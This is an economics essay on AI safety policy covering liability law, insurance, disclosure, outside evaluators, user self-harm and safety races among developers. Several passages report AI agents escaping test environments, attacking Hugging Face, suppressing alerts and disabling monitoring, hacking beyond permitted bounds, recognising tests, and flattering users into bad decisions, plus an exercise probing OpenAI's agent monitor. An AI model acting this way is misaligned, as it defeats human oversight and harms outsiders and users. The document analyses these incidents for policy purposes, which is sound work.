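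These small shares do not prove that there is too little safety research, because Samuelson's condition concerns the value of the next project, not the size of the total. If researchers had run out of promising ideas, 2% could be too much. Stronger evidence of a shortfall is that an outside company had to ask for the traces of an attack on itself, since sharing existing records takes little effort and the main drawback is the secrets they reveal. Governments can pay for safety research directly, and their money will add most where no developer would fund the project for its own use.

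## What liability law and insurance can correct

Developers may have to pay damages when their models harm strangers, so they already face a charge for some of the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay for all of it will take the efficient amount of care without a regulator, because its expected damages equal the expected harm. Damages also have an advantage over a Pigouvian tax, as Shavell (2011) explains in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. A tax authority has to work out the expected harm beforehand, whereas a court only has to make injurers pay for harm that has happened.

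Courts use two main rules. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm its model causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which economists usually take to mean every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. In the $1,000bn example, the $1bn safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, preventing $9bn of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would buy the safeguard under either rule, because doing so cuts its expected damages from $10bn to $1bn under strict liability and from $10bn to nothing under negligence.

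The rules differ over who bears the remaining $1bn of expected harm. Under negligence the victims bear it, so a developer could profit from a release whose benefits are too small to justify the risk. American courts mostly apply negligence and reserve strict liability for defective products and a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

### Courts or inspectors

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave four grounds for choosing between liability for damages and safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984): whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He favoured liability for the ordinary accidents that governments regulate little, but thought that activities with serious hazards to health or the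 environment needed direct constraints.

A developer usually knows more about its models than any official, because it trains and tests them and keeps the logs. The threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge, which a regulator would first have to obtain. But a company can know about a weakness and not fix it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. The developer's advantage is also smaller for disasters that have never happened, because its engineers have no past cases to learn from either.

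Courts cost less than inspectors because they examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* showed that this saving is built into negligence law, and that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do. If each release has a 1% chance of causing harm, an inspector has to check a hundred releases for every one that a court examines, on average. The saving hardly matters when the possible harm is enormous. A $10m inspection would cost about a thousandth of the $9bn of expected harm that the safeguard prevents.

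*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither liability nor regulation produces the right amount of care by itself. Regulators know too little about the risk, and under liability, companies take too little care if they might escape a suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. Shavell later reached a similar result for taxes, which he thought should cover only the harm for which nobody would sue. For example, if victims would sue after 60% of accidents, the tax would equal 40% of the expected harm.

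### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. It takes too little care because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Suppose the developer in the $1,000bn example has assets of $100bn. It expects to pay damages of $1bn without the safeguard (1% of $100bn) and $0.1bn with it, so the safeguard saves it $0.9bn. Since the safeguard costs $1bn, the developer skips it. The safeguard saves the developer more than it costs only if the developer has assets of more than about $111bn, and that threshold rises if a suit might fail.

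| Chance that victims win damages | Assets above which the developer buys the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 100% | $111bn |
| 50% | $222bn |
| 25% | $444bn |
| 10% | No amount is enough |

At 10%, even a developer that could pay the full $1,000bn would save only $0.9bn. These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard owes nothing, so the threshold falls from $111bn to $100bn.

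Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, assessed which AI developers are judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay a liability of $20bn, which he found was about the most commercial cover a company could buy. In December 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that could gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends, though it did not fund the study. However, his finding that the largest developers can pay weakens the usual argument for compulsory insurance.

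The leading start-ups have become far richer since then. Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash among non-bank companies (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). In November its stock market listing and a private share sale raised more than $107bn, a small part of it for the founders (NPR, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). A $20bn judgment would not bankrupt it. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue is running at $50bn a year, and it is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25tn (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI could probably raise $20bn too, although Trout warned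 that investors might withdraw after a disaster rather than invest more.

In the $1,000bn disaster, the owners could lose far more than the victims could collect. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3tn after their first day of trading, and bankruptcy would wipe that out, so its owners have much more than $111bn at stake. But the company also has nearly $900bn of computing commitments (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)), and its suppliers would claim alongside the victims. Anthropic can cancel some of those contracts, such as a SpaceX deal that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. If suppliers claimed $800bn alongside the victims' $1,000bn, and Anthropic had $240bn in cash, roughly its June reserves plus the money it raised in November, the victims would recover about 13 cents of each dollar they lost.

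Much of the $1.3tn reflects profits that investors expect in future. If a disaster drove customers away, the owners would lose that value whether or not anyone sued. Liability therefore adds to a developer's incentive to avoid a disaster mainly where its business would otherwise survive one.

Trout, like the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against a major accident, because competition for market share and overconfidence influence them more. This is only an intuition, and it concerns companies with access to enormous sums. A developer with assets of $1bn would save only $9m in expected damages by preventing the same disaster, and would refuse any safeguard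 that cost more.

### Proof, misuse and punitive damages

A victim who sues has to show that the developer's model caused the loss. A pensioner who loses $5,000 to a fraudulent message usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did, and a lawsuit could cost more than the loss. When agents from several companies cause damage by interacting, Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for much of it, because nobody could work out who caused what. Some victims may never learn that an AI agent harmed them. California says OpenAI's private count of more than 80 losses of control exceeds both what the company had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found, NPR reported. Requiring developers to keep logs and report escapes would therefore make lawsuits more effective.

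Criminals who misuse AI are often hard to find and too poor to pay damages, so victims and governments have started to sue the developer. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

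Unlike a telephone company, which does not listen to calls, a developer can screen requests and refuse some of them. This weakens the argument by opponents of such liability that developers are like telephone companies, which do not pay for frauds that callers commit. Still, a developer liable for every misuse would pay for crimes it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost. A negligence rule avoids this because a developer owes nothing if it has taken every worthwhile precaution. Some proposals would go further by protecting certified developers from suits over their customers' misuse.

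Courts can make up for suits that fail or that nobody brings by raising damages in the suits that succeed. If only half of all victims win, doubling their damages restores the developer's incentive to take care. This doesn't work once damages exceed the developer's assets, because a company with $100bn that is ordered to pay $2,000bn can still pay only $100bn. Weil proposed in 2024 that courts instead award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that show a developer was also risking a catastrophe too large to pay for. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement for these cases.

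Suppose the developer with $100bn also faces a 10% chance that its agents will escape and do $200m of damage, and that the same $1bn safeguard would cut this chance to 1%. Ordinary damages for an escape would add $18m to the safeguard's expected savings, still not enough for the developer to buy it. The larger disaster would cause $900bn of harm beyond what any court could collect, or $9bn in expectation. To make the developer pay that expected $9bn through damages for an escape, which has a 10% chance, a court would have to award $90bn for a $200m loss, 450 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

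A total award of about $1.1bn would be enough to make this developer buy the safeguard, and would fall within the Supreme Court's limit. Weil's idea could therefore improve incentives even if courts applied it cautiously. But to set the award, a court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that had not happened, which would remove the main advantage that damages have over a tax.

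### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, so the main legal test of the July attack is a case California brought on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its work. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This resembles a cost-benefit analysis, but an economist would ask which extra precautions were worth their cost.

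Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order would work much like regulation, with a judge setting the rules after an accident. It could prevent a later, larger disaster, which damages paid afterwards cannot do. But it would bind only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they should not have.

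The financial penalties look weak by comparison. At $2,500 for each violation, one violation for each of 80 losses of control would cost the two named defendants a total of $400,000, about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue at $50bn a year. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the $1,000bn example, a developer gains $1bn by skipping the safeguard. If a court takes that money back only after a disaster, the developer expects to lose 1% of it, or $10m.

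The case may also affect what developers choose to reveal. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If voluntary disclosures regularly become evidence against the companies that make them, lawyers will advise developers to publish less unless a rule requires disclosure.

### Faults that customers punish

Customers can give a developer reason to fix a fault without going to court. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files, which costs a typical business client $5,000 a year. Clients would pay up to $5,000 more a year for an agent without the fault, so a developer with 10,000 clients could spend nearly $50m a year on fixing it and still profit. Trout gives the example of models inventing facts, which makes financial firms slow to use AI for important work. A developer that solved this problem would win their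 business.

Clients can also leave. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, Muppidi and Hirsch reported. The option to leave matters because contracts give clients little protection. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business client at the previous twelve months' fees, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Large clients accept such terms because they have only a handful of developers to choose from.

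Customers have little reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that would mostly harm strangers. They also cannot learn much about a developer's safety from its record. If each release without a safeguard has a 1% chance of disaster, a developer that skips the safeguard ten times still has about a 90% chance of avoiding one. Until a disaster happens, it looks as safe as a careful rival and has lower costs. Trout therefore finds that developers have the weakest incentives to prevent large, rare accidents that harm outsiders. Seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, he gave as one example a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

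To show that developers neglect such risks, Trout cites press reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have more or much more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer people answered "much more", which suggests they worried most about catastrophes. But the survey measures opinion, and neither source shows which neglected precautions would have been worth their cost.

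### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could make up for a developer's lack of assets. Suppose the law required the developer in the $1,000bn example to insure against the whole disaster. A premium equal to the expected harm would be $10bn without the safeguard and $1bn with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard even if it had few assets. The law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental cases that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve the results.

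Insurers do not sell anything close to $1tn of cover. The American property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1tn, so one claim of that size would use up nearly all of it. Trout's $20bn ceiling is for a company that combines several of the largest policies, and he thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions include much of what people fear from a frontier model. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

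Actual cover is far below Trout's ceiling. CSIS, citing press reports from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI has about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, and says that specialist AI policies for other businesses have limits of $25m to $50m. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. Insurers lack the records they need to set prices, since payouts over false AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline's chatbot, to many millions. They also fear that a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurance normally relies on most customers having no claim in a given year.

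Even $20bn of compulsory cover would change some decisions. For the developer with $100bn of assets, the safeguard would now be worth buying, because it would cut the premium by $0.18bn as well as saving $0.9bn in expected damages. A developer with $1bn of assets would spend up to $189m on preventing the disaster, instead of $9m. But an insurer whose losses are capped at $20bn would lose the same amount whether a disaster did $20bn of harm or $1,000bn, so, like a judgment-proof developer, it will undervalue precautions against the worst outcomes.

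Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers counter this by leaving part of the loss with the client, inspecting its precautions, and charging more or refusing cover if those precautions are poor. Weil proposes that the insurer pay only after the developer's own assets have run out, which would keep those assets at risk. Trout doubts that reduced care should be the main concern, because other pressures on developers may be stronger.

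Insurers have sometimes improved safety. American fire insurers founded the association that still writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers paid for the crash tests that shaped vehicle design. Computer security may be a closer parallel for AI, and there Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found insurers much less effective. Their 2025 paper on the limits of liability and insurance for AI safety draws lessons from cyber insurers, which had struggled to establish which precautions work and to get clients to adopt them. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they studied how companies put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach to keep the findings out of court, which leaves insurers and other companies with less to learn from.

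CSIS gives a mixed account of the same history. It says that cyber insurers' requirements largely determined corporate security practice, but that after twenty years the market still could not verify what clients did, and so priced the risk without controlling it. Both can be true if clients learned to give the right answers on a questionnaire. An AI insurer that relied on questionnaires could similarly reward developers for claiming to isolate their test environments, whether or not the agents could get out.

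Trout proposes a narrow requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, preferably with one specialist insurer. He would not let them meet it with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, because the loss would stay within the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. For losses that no insurer could cover, the government could act as the last insurer, as it has for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If it did so for free, developers would have even less reason to prevent the worst disasters. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government should charge premiums that reflect the risk. These would amount to a Pigouvian tax, and officials would have to estimate the risk to set them.

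A specialist insurer with only a few clients could afford its own engineers and ask to inspect each developer's tests. Trout would ideally make the insurer a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to want those rivals inspected. But it would also have a reason to limit what inspectors saw of its own work, because its competitors would co-own the insurer.

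## What buyers and governments cannot see

An insurer would want to inspect a developer's tests because the developer knows things about its models that outsiders do not. Customers and governments face the same information asymmetry. This asymmetry can make a market fail even when a product does not harm third parties, because buyers who cannot recognise a better product will not pay extra for it.

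### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof set out the argument in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*. "Lemons" is American slang for bad used cars. The owner of a used car knows how good it is and the buyer does not, so buyers offer a price suited to a car of average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. Trade can stop, even though buyers would pay the owners' price if they knew the cars' condition.

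Suppose a safe AI system costs $90 to supply and is worth $100 to its buyer. An unsafe one costs $60 to supply and is worth $65, because its faults will cost the buyer $35. If buyers could tell the two apart, each safe sale would create a gain of $10 and each unsafe sale a gain of $5. If they cannot, and expect half the systems to be safe, they will pay at most $82.50, the average of $100 and $65. That does not cover the $90 cost of a safe system, so developers stop selling safe systems. Once buyers realize this, they offer at most $65, and only unsafe systems are sold.

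The result depends on the share of systems that are safe. If that share is s, buyers will pay up to 65 + 35s dollars, which reaches $90 when s is about 71%. But unlike the owner of a used car, who cannot change its quality, a developer chooses how much to spend on safety. When safe and unsafe systems sell at the same price, a developer saves $30 by building an unsafe one, so a market that starts with mostly safe systems may not keep them.

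Buyers who dislike uncertainty will offer even less. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty, λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ measures the buyer's dislike of risk. In the example σ is $17.50, so a buyer with a λ of 0.2 would pay $79, which is $3.50 less than the expected return. They argue that uncertainty about risk is already a major barrier to large companies using AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to reduce it.

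Certification is one way to do so. If an independent body can test systems and certify the safe ones for less than $10 each, a safe system can sell for up to $100 and still cover its costs. The limit is lower when developers can choose which kind to build. Competition would push the price of unsafe systems down to $60, leaving their buyers $5 better off, so buyers would prefer a certified system only if the certificate cost less than $5. The certificate must also be hard to get for an unsafe system. A developer that obtained one wrongly could sell a system worth $65 to buyers for $100, and so would pay up to $35 for the certificate.

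A guarantee can work without a certifier. If developers had to pay for their systems' faults, an unsafe system would cost its developer $95 ($60 plus $35 for faults), while a safe one would cost $90. Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. But the best-known indemnities cover copyright claims, and OpenAI caps its liability to business clients.

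Developers could also prove that their systems are safe. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that when good sellers can cheaply prove their quality, buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, which pushes the others to disclose too. This requires that the proof be credible and that buyers notice silence and penalize sellers for it.

The market for frontier AI has not collapsed, and its largest developers earn billions from business customers. More plausibly, it suffers from a milder version of Akerlof's problem, in which developers compete on the qualities buyers can check, such as speed or coding skill, and spend too little on the rest.

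### Hidden knowledge and shared ignorance

Not everything that buyers are ignorant of is something the developer knows, and the remedy depends on who has the knowledge.

| Who does not know | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, though the developer does | How often a coding agent deletes files | Disclosure, certification or a guarantee |
| The government, though the developer does | How often agents have escaped during tests | Reports to officials, or inspection |
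| Everyone, including the developer | Whether a new model could evade its monitors | More testing and research |

Even well-informed buyers would not give the government the information it needs. A buyer wants to know about the $35 of faults it would suffer, but has little reason to ask about dangers to strangers. Officials need to know about those dangers to set a rule or a charge, and developers have a motive to understate them. In the $1,000bn example, a developer that falsely reported having installed the safeguard would cut its Pigouvian charge by $9bn without spending the $1bn.

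When neither buyers nor developers can tell whether a system will prove safe, developers stay in the market, because none knows its own system to be better than average. Suppose every system costs $75 to make and buyers will still pay up to $82.50. Each sale then creates an average gain of $7.50. But the market produces too little research into the danger, because that research is a public good.

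Disclosure cannot help here because there is nothing to disclose. Requiring it may even do harm, since a developer that has to publish every dangerous ability it finds has a reason not to look. A duty to disclose therefore works better alongside a duty to test. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the central problem is to help the regulator and the developer learn about risks together while limiting the harm done in the process. They also consider honest disagreement about risk, which more disclosure may not settle.

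### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names the outside parties that tested its model or reports security incidents. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven complied, and the researchers gathered public information on six others with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores or publish more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

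| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |
| All 13 | 41 |

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since 2024 is only weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several of them stricter. Half as many companies submitted their own reports as in 2024, when those reports disclosed much unpublished information. But there were some real reversals. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it stopped doing so.

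The evidence that scores are low is stronger than the evidence that they fell, but the scores don't measure safety. A company gets as many points for publishing its organisation chart or water use as for publishing its tests of dangerous abilities, and it can get the point even if a test was badly designed. Wan and colleagues found that, on the matters closest to safety, companies often published results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters to buyers because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

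Five of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. If so, buyers are not treating silence as a bad sign, and the mechanism Grossman and Milgrom described is not working. A less worrying explanation is that large customers get the information they need privately, which an index of public information cannot capture. The assessed models are several generations old, and disclosure laws in California and the European Union may have changed practices since.

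Companies also have defensible reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show this information to outsiders who can then publish their conclusions, much as a certificate shows buyers that a system passed a test without revealing the test.

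### What outside evaluators may examine

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of earlier versions going back to GPT-4. But even those tests were of models heading for release, and the attack on Hugging Face arose earlier in development. Apollo Research, which evaluates models and so has an interest in wider access, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs.

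Outside evaluators gained more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. In October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

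The same month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model designs remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

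OpenAI followed on 16 November with a safety agreement with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as unreleased model versions, source code and monitoring systems (terms quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Critics thought this fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. One of them, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, nonetheless welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem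 free to talk to employees at all (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story).

Access has already proved useful. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and development, using material that Anthropic had not published. It concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR thought that one piece of Anthropic's evidence, a survey about the use of its models, was of little help in judging the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. An ordinary reader could not have judged the report as well. The review also suggests that Anthropic itself did not know how large the risk was. If so, publishing everything would not have settled the question.

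Governments depend on the same goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until an American review was complete. The institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute is now testing the latest generation of models, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. But the episode shows that a regulator without legal powers can lose access to a model for reasons unconnected with safety.

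### Harms that users do to themselves

Some people would make poor choices even if they knew everything the developer knows. An internality is a harm that users do to themselves because of a bias or error they do not allow for, as when someone means to spend ten minutes on an app each evening but always spends two hours. Better labels may not help, since the person already knows how much time they spend on the app.

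Suppose a chatbot costs $15 a month to supply and sells at that price. Each user gets $20 of benefit a month, but the chatbot also flatters some users into bad decisions that cost them $8 a month. If those users took this harm into account, they would value the chatbot at $12 and cancel. Because they don't, they keep paying and lose $3 a month. The developer has no commercial reason to fix the fault because it doesn't reduce subscriptions.

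Guerreiro and colleagues build this into a model of AI releases. Let u be the value of the system to each user, i the expected harm to the user, e the expected harm that one person's use does to each household, N the number of households and χ the weight of the outside harm that falls on the developer. If everyone agrees about the risks, the best policy is to withdraw the system when

(N + χ)e > u − i

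If users take the harm to themselves (i) into account, they will pay less for the system, and the developer withdraws it when χe > u − i. If they ignore i, the developer withdraws it only when χe > u. With no harm to outsiders (e = 0), it would then never withdraw the system, even if the system did its users more harm than good. The paper concludes that internalities separate private from social incentives more than externalities do, because the developer bears part of the harm to outsiders but none of the harm to users. That conclusion depends on the assumption that users ignore the harm to themselves completely, and most real users probably notice some of it.

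Evidence that chatbots exploit biases is strongest for flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering, even unintentionally.

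In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that many complained. It withdrew the update within days and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users can evidently spot gross flattery, and developers respond when they complain, but users would not complain about milder flattery that they enjoyed.

The evidence on lost skills is thinner. Guerreiro and colleagues cite an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which suggested that people who rely on AI to write essays engage less with the work and remember less of it. The experiment had only 54 participants, and the time saved may be worth losing some practice at essay writing. An internality exists only if chatbot use leaves people worse off by their own standards, and none of these studies followed people for long enough to measure that.

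### The charge of paternalism

Protecting people from their own choices seems to require a view of how they should live, unlike protecting strangers from a factory's smoke. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them, partly because each person knows their own life best and cares most about it. Officials also have biases, and they can call almost any choice they dislike a bias. For example, a user who enjoys an agreeable chatbot may be lonely rather than mistaken. Rules meant to protect people from their biases also apply to everyone else.

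Defenders of intervention reply that officials should apply the user's own standard. If someone repeatedly breaks a limit they set on their use, or regrets advice they would have rejected with a clearer head, an official who helps them is serving aims they already have. This answers Mill's worry only where such evidence exists, and it rules out banning a chatbot because officials find conversation with it undignified. Defenders also reply that users are not being left alone now. The developer decides how far a model agrees with its users and how it answers when they try to leave. The developer can also test millions of conversations to find out what keeps users talking.

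How much a rule intrudes on users matters as well. Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2003 that governments should favour measures that greatly help people who make errors and burden everyone else little. Suppose 10 of every 100 subscribers in the example lose $3 a month to flattery, while the other 90 gain $5. A ban would save the 10 a total of $30 and cost the 90 a total of $450. A monthly reminder that led the 10 to cancel, and wasted 10 cents' worth of time for each of the other 90, would save $30 at a cost of $9. If users ignored the reminder, as people ignore many warnings, it would waste their time with no benefit, so a regulator should test it on a sample first. The argument for firmer rules is stronger for children, whom even Mill excluded from his principle.

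### What customers and auditors already correct

Large customers can test a developer's claims themselves. A bank choosing a model for its helpline can run thousands of old queries through several models and compare the answers. If an unsafe system would cost the bank $35 on each of 100,000 units, it stands to lose $3.5m and will pay $1m for tests. A shop that buys ten units stands to lose only $350, so it will not pay for them. The shop may still benefit from the bank's tests, because developers often sell the same model to both and will fix a fault to keep the bank. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Pressure from professional buyers is a likely reason, although most of these firms are not at the frontier.

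Business buyers can test models for ordinary faults, which weakens the case for regulating to protect them from those faults. If 1,000 clients each spend $100,000 on similar tests, one shared certificate could save most of the $100m, but clients and developers can arrange that themselves through a trade body. Buyers' tests do less to protect everybody else, because a bank checks whether its helpline gives correct answers but has no reason to check whether the same model would help someone make a weapon. The bank never sees the models a developer uses internally. It also cannot rely on a model to behave in a test as it does in use, since the model may recognise the test.

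Reputation, like testing, protects buyers better than people who aren't customers. Outside audits could fill part of this gap, and developers have begun to invite them although no law requires it. Market pressure may be only part of the reason. OpenAI's announcement came months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, on the day California sued. ITPro reports that the company linked it to commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to independent assessment. Anthropic cites the same accord. Developers can narrow or withdraw the access they grant voluntarily, and Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

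Both companies also choose their own evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests why this matters. Factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

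## How the number of competing firms affects safety and prices

A developer may know that its tests are inadequate and still hurry because it expects a rival to release first, so an honest auditor's findings may not slow it down. A policy that reduces the number of firms may ease this competitive pressure, but it may also weaken competition so much that customers pay more.

### Two developers who may hurry

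Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hurry or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest case of a safety race, in which each developer cuts safety effort because it expects its rivals to do so. Promising to be careful does not help, because either developer would gain by breaking the promise. An enforced rule helps if the penalty for breaking it is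 more than 1. With a fine of 2, A would get 2 by hurrying and 3 by being careful if B is careful, and −1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful if B hurries.

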